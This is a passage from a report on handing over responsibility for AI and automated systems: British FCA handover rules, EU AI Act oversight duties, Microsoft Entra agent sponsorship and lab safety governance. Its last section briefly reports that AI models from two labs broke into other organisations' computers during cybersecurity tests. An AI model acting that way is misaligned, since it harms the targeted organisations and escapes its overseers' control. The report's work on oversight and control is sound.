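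The inquiries do establish that the failures in Tom's story happen to real organisations with large legal departments. Unlike the hospital trials, they also show what successors could and couldn't stop. In three of the four cases, somebody in charge had enough authority to prevent the harm, but either lacked the context or had it and went ahead anyway. Aujard's position comes closest to the double bind, because he was responsible for legal advice on prosecutions that a more senior colleague could insist on continuing. In none of the four was the main problem that an owner, like Tom, had the right to stop a system but no working way to do it. That may be because such cases are rare, or because an owner who can't stop a system usually finds out before anyone calls an inquiry.

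## Laws and regulations that govern a change of owner

Few laws cover the handover from one accountable person to another, but British financial regulation does. Certain senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start, each is personally accountable for a stated area of the firm, and many firms must by law brief them when they take over. The European Union's AI Act does not require such a briefing, but it does require the people who oversee certain AI systems to have the authority to step in.

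### The British handover rule, clause by clause

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms behave. The FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, a short section of its handbook, mixes binding rules with guidance on how to meet them:

| What the FCA asks for | Status |
|---|---|
| The firm takes all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager all the information and material they could reasonably expect to need | Rule |
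| The new manager has it when the new duties start | Rule |
| Whoever supervises the new manager gets what they need too | Rule |
| The firm has a policy on handovers and keeps adequate records of the steps it took | Rule |
| The material covers unresolved or possible breaches, and regulators' unresolved concerns | Guidance |
| It is practical and helpful, "not just a record" | Guidance |
| It assesses which issues should come first | Guidance |
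| It includes "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures" | Guidance |
| The predecessor contributes what they know and think relevant, including their opinions | Guidance |
| The predecessor may prepare a handover certificate | Guidance, optional |
| The firm considers doing the same for its other managers | Guidance |

The rule requires "all reasonable steps", so a firm doesn't break it just because one fact was missed. The duty falls on the firm, not the person leaving. How much information the firm must provide depends on what the newcomer could reasonably expect, which is a better test than what the predecessor thinks is worth mentioning. Ruth may have thought the flood exclusion too temporary to mention, but Tom could certainly have expected to be told on his first day that the system was automatically refusing to pay a whole class of claims.

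The rule also applies when an existing senior manager's job changes, so it covers reorganisations as well as resignations. Briefing the supervisor is a useful precaution because someone else will then know the main problems if the new manager also leaves after a month.

The clause on breaches covers "possible" ones, so the FCA wants the successor to hear even about unconfirmed suspicions, which people are most tempted to leave out. The request for priorities helps keep the successor from being overloaded. At the Post Office, Jane MacLeod could have started with a list of the five things that worried her predecessor most.

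The certificate is optional because the FCA accepts that asking the predecessor for one will sometimes be impractical. Presumably this includes cases where the manager has died, fallen ill or left in anger. For an ordinary departure, the FCA wants "an orderly transition", but it doesn't prescribe any overlap or a statement of acceptance.

### Which firms and which people

The FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, the chapter that contains the handover rule, applies to banks, most insurers under the Solvency II capital rules, and "enhanced scope" firms, meaning larger or more complex firms of other kinds. On 10 July 2026 the FCA reduced the number of enhanced scope firms by raising several of the size thresholds by about 30%, according to the law firm Travers Smith (2026). The threshold for assets under management, for example, rose from £50 billion to £65 billion.

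Tom's employer would probably have to follow the rule if it is a British insurer of any size. The rule wouldn't help Tom, because he manages one claims system and isn't a senior manager in the regulator's sense. It would apply if the insurer replaced its chief operating officer, for example. For people at Tom's level, the FCA suggests only that the firm consider using the same procedures. The insurer could therefore meet every binding part of SYSC 25.9 and still hand over the claims system exactly as it did.

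### Information without powers

Everything the firm must provide is "information and material". SYSC 25.9 contains nothing about access rights, budgets or the authority to stop anything.

The same chapter requires a firm to keep a "management responsibilities map", which names its senior people and sets out who is responsible for what and who reports to whom. The map must always be up to date and have no gaps, partly so that the FCA can see who is accountable if something goes wrong. Most insurers in the chapter's scope must keep each old version for ten years. British regulation therefore treats recording who is responsible and passing on context as separate duties. A firm that updates its map on the day someone leaves has met only the first, and neither duty requires it to check that the new person can stop a system.

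This is sensible for a chief operating officer, whose authority comes with the job, as a hospital doctor's does, and who can order the IT department to create a missing account. The reasoning is weaker for automated systems, where the power to stop something may belong to one login or to one named contact in a vendor's contract. Arguably, a manager can't do the job "effectively", the FCA's word, without knowing who can stop a system. On that reading, a proper handover would have told Tom that the only account able to pause payments was about to disappear, but it wouldn't have given him a new one.

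### How a handover counts when something goes wrong

If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the FCA can take action against the senior manager responsible for the activity where the breach occurred. According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, the manager is liable if they didn't take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. To work out what the manager was responsible for, the FCA looks at the map and the manager's own statement of responsibilities.

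When the FCA judges whether a manager's steps were reasonable, it also considers how long they had been in the role and whether there was an orderly transition and handover when they started. A bad handover can therefore count in a new manager's favour, though presumably less so as the months pass. If the handover included a written warning about a possible breach, the manager can hardly claim to have been unaware of it.

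This gives a cynical newcomer a reason not to ask too many questions. Air traffic controllers have no such reason, because they share the blame for a poor briefing. In finance, the regulator can guard against deliberate ignorance by also expecting a new manager to find things out.

The closest thing to a test case on how much a newcomer should find out predates the present regime. John Pottage became chief executive of two UBS companies in September 2006. He made an initial assessment of the business and ordered a comprehensive review of its controls in July 2007, according to the Law Gazette's *Financial services*. The companies were later fined £8 million after four employees made unauthorised trades, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, tried to fine Pottage £100,000 as well. According to a summary by Citibank, the FSA said that his initial assessment was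 ineffective, that he hadn't properly questioned the assurances others gave him, and that he had started the review too late despite a series of warning signals.

The Upper Tribunal cleared him in April 2012. JD Supra (2012) reports that the tribunal required clear evidence of what the FSA could reasonably have expected of him on his appointment. City AM's *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker* reports that the tribunal also thought he had dealt reasonably with problems as they arose before July 2007. As the new chief executive, he had spent about ten months handling problems one at a time before he ordered a full review. The decision shows that the regulator can't simply point to what a successor failed to discover. It doesn't give every successor ten months, since another business might have stronger warning signs.

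The FSA's complaint was about what Pottage should have found out for himself, rather than what his predecessor had told him. There have been few cases of any kind under the present regime, in force since March 2016, and it is hard to find one in which a handover decided the outcome. When the regulator of banks' financial soundness fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, JD Supra counted it as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine the chief executive of BancTrust Investment Bank £99,600 in a case about disclosure to regulators, and he has taken the matter to the Upper Tribunal, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* (2026). So nobody can yet say with much confidence how far a poor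 handover would protect a new manager.

### Temporary cover after a sudden departure

An orderly transition needs some notice. When a senior manager falls ill or resigns and stops work the same day, the 12-week rule lets the firm appoint a stand-in without the FCA's approval.

The 12-week rule became more generous on 24 April 2026. Previously a firm had to apply for a permanent replacement and receive approval within the 12 weeks. Now, as Travers Smith explains, it only has to apply in that time, and the stand-in can stay until the FCA decides. In one of the FCA's worked examples, the stand-in does the job for 17 weeks. The firm applies five weeks after the stand-in starts, withdraws the application two weeks later, and proposes somebody else two weeks after that. The FCA approves the second candidate after another eight weeks.

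The absence has to be temporary or reasonably unforeseen. A retirement agreed a year ahead doesn't qualify, because the firm had time to find a successor. A firm also can't extend the limit by changing the stand-in. If it replaces one after ten weeks, the next normally gets only the remaining two.

Another of the FCA's examples allows something close to an overlap: a manager with a long notice period stops doing the job immediately but stays on as a consultant to help with the handover. The firm may use the 12-week rule even though the manager is still at the firm, because the absence begins when they give up the role. This arrangement might have prevented the Post Office's confusion over having two general counsel.

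Accountability is divided in the meantime. The stand-in does the daily work, must be fit and proper for it, and must follow the conduct rules for senior managers. But firms must allocate certain "prescribed responsibilities" to approved senior managers, so the stand-in can't take these over unless they are already a senior manager of the firm. These responsibilities should go to another senior manager, who then answers for matters the stand-in deals with every day. Unless the firm also gives that manager real authority over the stand-in's decisions, they will be accountable for decisions they can't control.

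As worded, the handover rule doesn't seem to cover the stand-in. It applies to people who are becoming senior managers and to senior managers whose duties change, and an unapproved stand-in is neither. It does cover the colleague who takes on the prescribed responsibilities. The FCA says that the stand-in should have the necessary knowledge, but its guidance about the predecessor's contribution is part of the handover rule. The protection is therefore weakest after a sudden departure, when the new person needs it most and the old one is least likely to write anything down. The FCA's main answer is for firms to prepare in advance. They should keep an up-to-date succession plan for every senior manager and can also write longer notice periods into their contracts.

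### What the FCA expects of firms that use AI

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI, including 20 short case studies. The examples create no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes, so the existing rules on senior managers apply to AI.

The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage onwards. Mondaq (2026) adds that they don't have to be technical experts, but must understand enough to oversee the system and challenge how people use it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a senior manager could avoid responsibility by saying it lies with whoever runs IT. A new head of claims therefore takes on every AI tool in the claims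 department, including any left out of the handover. An inventory would help identify these tools, and Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA encourages firms to keep one for their AI agents.

Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that other firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

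Late governance is especially awkward for a successor. A firm can easily record the reason for a payment limit on the day it sets one, but if it compiles its records a year later, it has to reconstruct the reason from memory, and the person who remembers may have left. Escalation routes also go out of date if they lead to a person rather than a post, as in Ruth's system, where the route ended in her old mailbox.

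The FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit teams to have enough expertise to challenge the use of AI and appropriate authority to intervene. This partly addresses the lack of such powers in SYSC 25.9, but it applies to standing departments and is only an illustration of good practice. The practices these law firms describe cover who is accountable while a system runs, not how that person hands it over.

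SYSC 25.9 shows that a regulator thinks successors need opinions and priorities, but it is not evidence that they get them. Banks had worked under the senior managers regime for ten years when the FCA found that some financial firms had still launched AI tools without deciding who could challenge them. Such failures matter more as AI use spreads, and 86% of respondents to a Bank of England and FCA survey now report using AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Practice may improve if the FCA begins to check, and lawyers quoted in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) expect it to do so through both supervision and enforcement.

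### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act deals much more directly with the power to intervene. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must build it so that people can oversee it properly. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. Under Article 26(2), the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. These duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

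Neither the British handover rule nor the AI Act's oversight duties would normally protect Tom. He isn't a senior manager, his company is British, and the high-risk uses that the Act lists for insurance are risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, not the payment of flood claims. But suppose both applied to him:

| What Tom lacked | Would the British handover rule supply it? | Would Articles 14 and 26(2) supply it? |
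|---|---|---|
| The reason for the flood exclusion | Yes | Doubtful, since they concern what the system can do more than what its owners decided |
| Ruth's view of what to fix first | Yes, under the guidance | No |
| A working way to pause payments | No | Yes |
| Knowledge of what a pause does to queued claims | Probably | Probably, through training |
| A moment at which he accepted the job | No | No |

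British regulators require context to be passed on, while European legislators require authority and ability to be provided. A company that wanted a complete handoff could combine these duties, but it would have to add its own requirement that the new owner accept the responsibility.

Article 26(2) doesn't mention a change of overseer, but the duty concerns whoever has the task, so the natural reading is that a new overseer must have the training and authority from the first day. An employer who gave the job to somebody without a working account would fall short immediately, however well equipped the previous overseer was. The Article leaves open where the new overseer's knowledge should come from and whether the predecessor has to contribute. Courts will have had little occasion to settle this before the duties apply.

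The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to defining who is responsible for managing the most serious risks at every level of the organisation, and to giving those people adequate resources, including staff, money, computing power and access to information. This rightly pairs responsibility with the means to carry it out, similar to the condition that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. But the commitment covers only how a company should be organised at any given time, and sets no procedure for when one of those people resigns.

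### Does personal liability produce defensive paperwork?

A manager who can be fined for what they knew has a reason to write cautiously. The law firm Doyle Clayton calls the requirements on senior managers "incredibly broad", and when a duty is broad and its limits are unclear, the safe course is to document everything. The outgoing manager lists 200 issues so that nobody can accuse them of hiding one, and the successor signs for a file too long to read. Managers also become less candid. A successor needs to hear opinions like "I think we have been underpaying flood victims", but that sentence is also evidence against the person who wrote it. A lawyer who reviews the draft may well replace it with a phrase as vague as the "associated issues" that the Post Office's board heard about.

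The FCA's guidance partly addresses this, though it can't make a frightened person candid. A firm could not easily defend a file of 200 unranked issues as good practice, because such a file is "just a record" with no assessment of priorities.

A better reply is that liability also gives people reasons to speak up. A departing manager who uses the handover to report a possible breach can later prove they passed it on, whereas one who kept quiet has only their word. An honest successor has reason to press for the information, because they will one day have to explain even the problems they never heard about. The FCA says the main purpose of its penalties is to deter misconduct, and deterrence might work this way at a handover.

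Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is larger. Because there have been so few cases against senior managers, both the fear and the deterrent may be weaker in practice than the rules suggest.

The current reforms are reducing the paperwork that firms send to the regulator. Firms can now send the FCA their updated statements of responsibilities in batches, up to six months apart, so the regulator's record of who does what may lag behind the firm's. The government also plans to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Travers Smith lists no change to the handover rule among the FCA's amendments. Keeping that rule seems right, since telling the regulator late who holds a post does less damage than failing to brief the new holder.

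Firms can also reduce the problem themselves. The FCA requires records of the steps a firm took, and a single page might be enough to list who met whom, when, and which documents changed hands. The briefing can then be short and ranked, with the long file kept for reference, and the outgoing manager can explain the opinions in person to someone who can ask what they mean.

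## What happens to AI agents when their owner leaves

When an employee leaves, the company's identity software closes their account and withdraws their access. The same software now keeps identities for AI agents, and some products can reassign a departing employee's agents without anyone briefing the new owner. Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a useful example because Microsoft publishes its manual and a website tracks changes to it. Entra is the directory where many companies record their staff and what each person is allowed to access, and Agent ID extends it to agents.

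### Owners, sponsors and managers

In Microsoft Entra, an agent's "owner" is a technical administrator. The accountable person, whom this report has so far called the owner, is the "sponsor", who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it.

| Role in Entra | Usually held by | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (optional) | A developer or IT specialist, sometimes another program | Change settings and credentials, appoint owners and sponsors, disable, re-enable, restore or permanently delete the agent | |
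| Sponsor (required) | A business or product manager | Disable or soft-delete the agent, change its sponsors, request access for it | Change its settings, re-enable it or restore it |
| Manager (optional) | The person the agent "reports to" in the hierarchy | Request access for the agent's user account | Modify or delete the agent |

A soft deletion is one that an owner or administrator can reverse. Only the sponsor is required, so a company can run an agent that has no owner. The company then needs an administrator to change the agent's settings or credentials, or to restart it.

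A sponsor can stop an agent but not restart it. Microsoft's manual used to list enabling agents among a sponsor's powers, but Microsoft later removed it. The correction appears in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, a page on the website that tracks the manual. A sponsor who learned the role from an older copy may think it is harmless to switch an agent off for a minute, not knowing that they can't switch it back on.

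Some agents also have an ordinary user account, for services that expect a human user. An earlier entry, *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), explains that this account can have its own sponsors, who can't change it. Microsoft therefore advises companies to treat the sponsor of the agent's identity as the one responsible. If the user account also needs a sponsor, that should be the same person or group.

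Most people probably become sponsors without thinking much about it. If someone creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra normally makes that person the sponsor. Administrators are exempt so that they don't become accountable for every agent in the company. Simform, a consultancy that helps companies build agents on Microsoft's platform, points out that Microsoft's agent-building tool, Copilot Studio, creates an agent's identity before anyone publishes or reviews the agent. Someone who spent an afternoon trying out an idea may therefore be accountable for the agent a year later.

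### A departure, step by step

Suppose that Ruth had also built an agent that reads flood claims and emails customers for missing documents. She created it, so she is its sponsor. Her line manager is Martin, and Tom is taking over the claims system. If the insurer's administrator has set everything up, her departure goes like this:

1. The personnel department enters Ruth's last day. This can start a "lifecycle workflow", a series of tasks that an administrator has prepared for people who leave or change jobs. The administrator has to choose what triggers it, whom it covers and which tasks it includes, as Microsoft explains.
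2. One task transfers Ruth's sponsorships to her manager. Martin becomes the agent's sponsor.
3. Another task emails Martin about the change, and a third emails any co-sponsors. Each message goes out only if the administrator included that task.
4. The agent goes on emailing customers with the permissions it had before.

The sponsorship passes up the hierarchy to Martin rather than to Tom. The insurer's register now lists Tom as the owner of the claims system, while Entra lists Martin as the sponsor of an agent that works inside it, so each can reasonably assume that the other is watching the agent. Somebody still has to move the sponsorship from Martin to Tom, which none of the three tasks does.

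Agents also accumulate with managers. If Martin has 20 staff who each sponsor five agents, and a quarter of those staff leave in a year, he inherits 25 agents, most of which he has never used.

All three tasks concern sponsors. If Ruth was the agent's only technical owner as well, nothing in this sequence appoints another one.

Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns companies against leaving out the notices. Without them, sponsorship would pass to the manager while the agent kept its permissions, and "no human actively knows they are now responsible". The agent would have a named sponsor but still be orphaned in practice, because Martin would have the power to stop it but no reason to look at it.

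### Is the transfer automatic?

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the second step. In its overview of agent governance, Microsoft says that sponsorship automatically passes to the manager when a sponsor leaves, and the warning about silent transfers is based on the same assumption. But the instructions for administrators list the transfer as a task that somebody has to select.

The newest version of those instructions is probably more accurate. An earlier version listed only the two email tasks, so Microsoft added the transfer task later. The general guide to managing agents, where Microsoft says the transfer is automatic, still mentions only two tasks, which suggests that nobody has updated that part. When Microsoft announced the general release of Agent ID, it presented the transfer as a feature of new workflow templates. Microsoft also offers the transfer task in the workflow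 for people who are leaving, where it would be redundant if the transfer were automatic.

Simform reaches the same conclusion and adds that the transfer needs a name in the manager field of the leaver's directory entry. It found no documented fallback if the field is empty. In its invented example, a finance manager builds an agent and later resigns. Her department head had already left and nobody had entered a new manager for her, so the agent keeps running under her name. Simform sells help with such problems, but anyone can check its point by looking for empty manager fields.

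This doesn't prove that Entra never transfers a sponsorship automatically. A company could check in an hour by making a test employee the sponsor of a test agent, processing that employee as a leaver, and seeing who is then listed as the sponsor. Until then, it should assume that sponsorships don't transfer unless an administrator has built the workflow.

Contractors need a separate check. Entra allows guests from outside the company to be sponsors, and the client's personnel department may never hear that a contractor has left their own employer. A workflow triggered by a change in the personnel record would then not start.

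### What the new sponsor can do on the first day

The mechanism is strongest at passing on authority. At Tom's insurer, the register of owners and the power to pause payments were in different systems, so updating one did not change the other. In Entra, the sponsor's entry is both the record and the permission, so once Martin is named there, he can disable the agent from his own account page without asking IT. Nobody could accidentally remove that power by deleting Ruth's account.

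Martin's authority is narrow, though. If the agent starts asking customers for the wrong document, he can't correct the instruction. He has to stop the agent completely or find a technical owner. If Ruth was the only one, he can only turn to an administrator who has probably never handled a claim.

Splitting the sponsor and owner roles is sensible because a business manager who could edit credentials might accidentally open a security hole, which a sponsor who can only switch agents off can't do. The split also keeps one person from restarting an agent that others want stopped. However, a new sponsor may hesitate to switch off an agent they can't restart, particularly on a Saturday when the technical owner is away. A trial of the off switch, which would have been very useful to Tom, needs an owner standing by to turn the agent back on.

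Martin also needs to know what else would stop along with the agent. Entra creates agent identities from a "blueprint", a template that can hold permissions and rules for many agents. Disabling the blueprint blocks every agent made from it. In Microsoft Foundry, a development tool, unpublished agents in the same project share one identity, and an agent gets its own only when it is published. Disabling that shared identity to stop one experiment would presumably stop the project's other unpublished agents too.

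The mechanism passes on little context. Martin can look up the agent's name, description, status, permissions and sign-in record. These would show him that the agent can read the claims mailbox and did so this morning, but not why Ruth excluded letters from brokers. He would find the reason in Entra only if she had typed it into the description.

Martin also doesn't have to accept anything. Microsoft says the workflows ensure that every change of sponsor triggers notification and "human acknowledgment", but it describes no step in which the recipient confirms. Two of the tasks send an email, and the third changes the sponsor. An air traffic controller stays at the position until a colleague responds, but Ruth will leave on her last day even if Martin hasn't opened his email.

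### A default successor or an expiry date

A default successor is still better than none, and Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* explains why. If an agent behaves strangely during a security incident, the response team needs someone who can judge whether the behaviour is normal and have the agent suspended. The agent also needs a sponsor to request access on its behalf through the proper channel. Martin may know nothing about flood claims, but he is senior enough to find out, and the team can reach him by phone in five minutes.

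A company can also make a group the sponsor, so that the agent still has a sponsor when one person leaves. In Entra, every member of the group then has a sponsor's powers. This preserves some context if two or three members work with the agent. A group of 40 brings back the problem of many hands, since each member can assume that someone else reads the notices.

The main alternative is to let the agent's permission expire unless someone renews it. Entra can already do this for the part of an agent's access that a company grants through an "access package", a bundle of permissions with an end date. As the date approaches, the sponsor gets a notice and can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access.

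The two approaches differ in what they do when everyone is inattentive. After a transfer to the manager, silence means that the agent carries on. With an end date, silence means that it loses access. Microsoft has been adding other options in the same direction:

| Mechanism | If nobody does anything | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the line manager | The agent continues under a new name | A manager who hasn't noticed |
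| Access package with an end date | The agent loses the access in that package | Permissions it got in other ways, such as from its blueprint |
| Inactivity policy (preview) | Entra disables the agent after 90 idle days and deletes it after 455 | Any agent that is still busy |
| Periodic reconfirmation (preview) | An enforcement action follows, after any grace period | A sponsor who confirms without looking |

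The details of both preview features come from *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a list of short summaries on the same tracking site, and Microsoft may still change them. The features are recent. In May 2026, someone asked on Microsoft's community site, under an event notice from Emily_Perina (2026), whether a company could make its agents expire or have people reconfirm them. A Microsoft employee replied that companies handled such reviews manually for the time being.

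The inactivity policy suits abandoned experiments, which matter because, as Microsoft warns, a dormant agent can keep its access long after its purpose has ended. But Ruth's agent writes to customers every day, so it would never trigger the policy. When ownership changes, a busy agent that nobody understands is more worrying than a dormant one.

An end date can also cause problems. If the renewal notice goes to Ruth's closed mailbox, the agent could lose access to the claims folder on the weekend of the next storm, and customers would not get their letters. It might also lose only part of its access, so that it could still send email but no longer read the claims. Renewal also easily becomes a habit. If Martin's 25 agents come up for renewal every three months, he has 100 decisions a year, and he will probably approve most of them in a few seconds each.

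Strict limits can also make agents harder to track. Microsoft cautions that blocking all agents may push teams towards older, less visible kinds of software account. Expiry dates that keep interrupting useful work could plausibly have the same effect on a smaller scale.

The choice should depend on which would do more harm, the agent stopping suddenly or running for a few weeks under an ill-informed sponsor. An end date is clearly better for an agent that summarises meetings, since hardly anyone is hurt if it stops. If sick or stranded people depend on the agent, a sudden stop could be worse. A company can also combine the two approaches by making the line manager the sponsor at once, so that somebody can act, and letting the agent's riskier permissions lapse after 30 days unless the manager or a proper successor confirms them. If those permissions lapsed, Ruth's agent could still acknowledge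 claims but not reject any.

### Agents that never reach the register

These mechanisms work only for agents listed in the directory. A register of agents comes partly from issuing identities. Microsoft is merging its registers into Agent 365, its product for managing agents across a company. According to Simform, new Copilot Studio agents have needed an Entra identity since July 2026, but some older agents keep their previous registrations, and at least one other Microsoft tool for building agents doesn't use these identities. Microsoft began moving the remaining Copilot Studio agents automatically in September.

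Simform also cites Microsoft's results, which reported that Agent 365 had nearly 40 million registered agents at tens of thousands of companies two months after its launch. That averages somewhere between 400 and 2,000 agents per company, depending on how many tens of thousands of companies there are. The count comes from Microsoft, which sells Agent 365, and doesn't show how many of the agents do anything. But with so many agents, companies probably can't hold a meeting between two people to hand over each one, and will have to decide which agents warrant one.

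A register also preserves any error in the first entry. If Ruth named herself as sponsor of an agent that the legal department controlled, the workflow will pass the wrong responsibility to Martin. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* recommends that companies settle who fills each role, and how sponsorship moves when people do, before they switch on any automation. This is sensible advice, but a company already running several hundred agents will have to do that work late.

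### What a successor inherits with the agent

Sponsorship concerns the agent's identity. The agent's behavior depends on several other things Ruth left behind, and Entra's entry for the agent doesn't list most of them.

The agent's prompts are its standing instructions, written in ordinary language. Anyone can read them, unlike program code, but a successor may not know why each instruction is there. "Do not mention the excess in the first email" could have come from a lawyer, a complaint or Ruth's own taste. An odd-looking sentence may be there to stop one particular mistake, and a successor who deletes it while tidying the prompt may bring the mistake back.

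Many agents also store memories of earlier work. Suppose Ruth told the agent in March not to chase customers in one flooded village because the post wasn't arriving. If the agent saved that as a general rule, it may still be following it in October. No setting would have changed and no log would show a fault, so Tom would see only that customers in one place never send their documents. He should read the stored memory or have somebody clear it, though that would also delete anything useful. It is also worth asking the agent why it skips the village, but the answer could be plausible and made up.

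The agent signs in with its own keys or certificates, which don't change when it gets a new sponsor or when Ruth's account is closed. If she kept a copy on a laptop or pasted one into another program, it may still work after she leaves. Microsoft recommends replacing credentials before re-enabling a compromised agent. It also seems reasonable to replace them whenever a technical owner leaves, provided the new owner first finds out which other programs rely on the old ones.

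An agent's permissions can also grow after it is approved. When a company sets up a blueprint, it can list exactly which permissions the agents inherit, or let them inherit every allowed permission for a given service. Under the second setting, the agents automatically get any permission later added to the blueprint. The form Ruth's director approved in January may then describe an agent with much less access than the one Martin receives. Microsoft advises starting with the explicit list, which also makes it easier for a successor to see what the agent can access.

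Finally, the model behind the agent may have changed. AI companies replace their models often, and an agent that calls "the latest version" will change even if nobody at the insurer edits it. If Ruth tested the agent on 200 old claims before it went live, her results describe the model in use at the time. A newer model might handle claims better overall and still respond differently to one of her instructions. Her successor, Tom, needs to know which model the company tested, which one runs now, and who decides when it changes. If Ruth kept her 200 claims, running them again is probably the fastest way for Tom to learn how the agent behaves, and the claims would also show him what she thought worth testing.

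### When control moves to an outside platform

Control over an agent can also shift gradually from the company to a supplier while the accountable person stays the same. In that case, there is no departure to prompt a handoff.

This can happen with Entra's blueprints. A software company can offer one blueprint to many customers, who each create their own agents from it. Microsoft now warns that disabling such a blueprint everywhere can make related agents at other organisations fail or lose functions. If Ruth's agent came from a vendor that also serves 50 other insurers, the vendor could stop all their agents in one step. That is valuable when the vendor discovers a dangerous fault. But the vendor could also do it on a commercial whim, and Martin, who answers for the agent, might first hear about it from his customers.

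The insurer can still switch off its own agent, but it no longer has sole say over whether the agent keeps running. It has probably also lost much of its say over how the agent behaves, since the vendor may choose the model and write the prompts. Ferreira's separation of an agent's mandate from its ownership describes how such an arrangement starts. Later, the customer's staff who understood the agent leave, and nobody replaces their knowledge because the vendor seems to be taking care of it.

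Microsoft also makes some of the decisions about its customers' agents. It decided that new Copilot Studio agents must have Entra identities and when to move older agents to them, and it decides which safeguards need an extra licence. Simform notes that customers can view the list of agents and disable one at no extra cost, while some of the wider controls require a paid product. Most customers probably gain from the defaults, but the person who answers for the agents didn't choose them and may not know when they change.

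This danger predates AI. Banks have depended on outside payment networks and data centres for decades, and they manage with contracts that require notice of changes. With agents, the supplier can affect more of the decision-making. A vendor that rewrites a prompt might change which claims the insurer pays, whereas moving a data centre to new machines doesn't. British regulation holds the senior manager accountable in either case. A company could require its suppliers to report any change of model, prompt or permissions to whoever holds a particular post, rather than to a named employee.

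### How many agents have an owner who can act?

Surveys give only a rough idea. The Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026 is among the better ones because regulators ran it, but only 105 of its 196 respondents gave full responses. Even if those 105 were a random sample of financial firms, a question that only they answered would have a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. They probably aren't a random sample, since a firm with a tidy inventory of its AI systems finds a long questionnaire easier to finish. The survey also covers only British finance, where the law already requires firms to name accountable people.

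A vendor's survey, in which 82% of respondents had found unapproved AI agents, is weaker evidence. Companies in this market sell tools for finding such agents, and people who answer their surveys are likely to be worried about the problem already. The figure also counts every organisation that found at least one, so a bank with 2,000 registered agents and one unapproved agent would count the same as a company that had lost track of all its agents.

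Interviews give more detail but cover few people, and those by Engel and Duske and in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* were mainly with people who design or supervise governance. People who have recently inherited agents could better describe what was handed over with them.

Even a perfect survey of named owners would miss the main problem. Tom's insurer could truthfully report that its claims system has an accountable person. So could a company whose sponsorships had all passed silently to managers who never read the email and may not know they are responsible. It would be more useful to ask owners whether they know they are responsible for the agent, whether they have ever stopped it or a test copy of it, and whether they spoke to the previous owner before taking over.

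## Handoffs inside AI laboratories in 2026

The companies that build the models behind these agents also need people who can stop them. In the spring and summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Both companies later published accounts of what went wrong and what they were changing. OpenAI was replacing its head of safety systems that July.

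### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

At OpenAI, who is responsible depends on what the model is doing. For releases, the main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

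OpenAI's published rules for training are newer. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, each document would be a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in other safety-critical industries. By November, the company required a safety review before each new stage and could refer decisions to the advisory group or a board committee, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The staff on call matter most once a test or training job is running, and OpenAI has specified their powers only since the summer.

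OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The framework makes one OpenAI company legally responsible in the United States and another, based in Ireland, legally responsible in the EU. This responsibility stays with the companies when employees leave, but a person still has to be available to respond to incidents at any hour.

The same framework mentions several posts whose holders may propose changes to it, including Head of Safety Systems and Head of Preparedness. Like a RACI chart, it can stay accurate when one of them leaves. It has no procedure for passing a post to a successor, so it doesn't require a briefing, a period of overlap or the successor's acceptance.

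When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it must document its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This record would help someone who later takes over responsibility for the model.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The rewrite would be a convenient time to add a rule about successors.

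### A new head of safety systems

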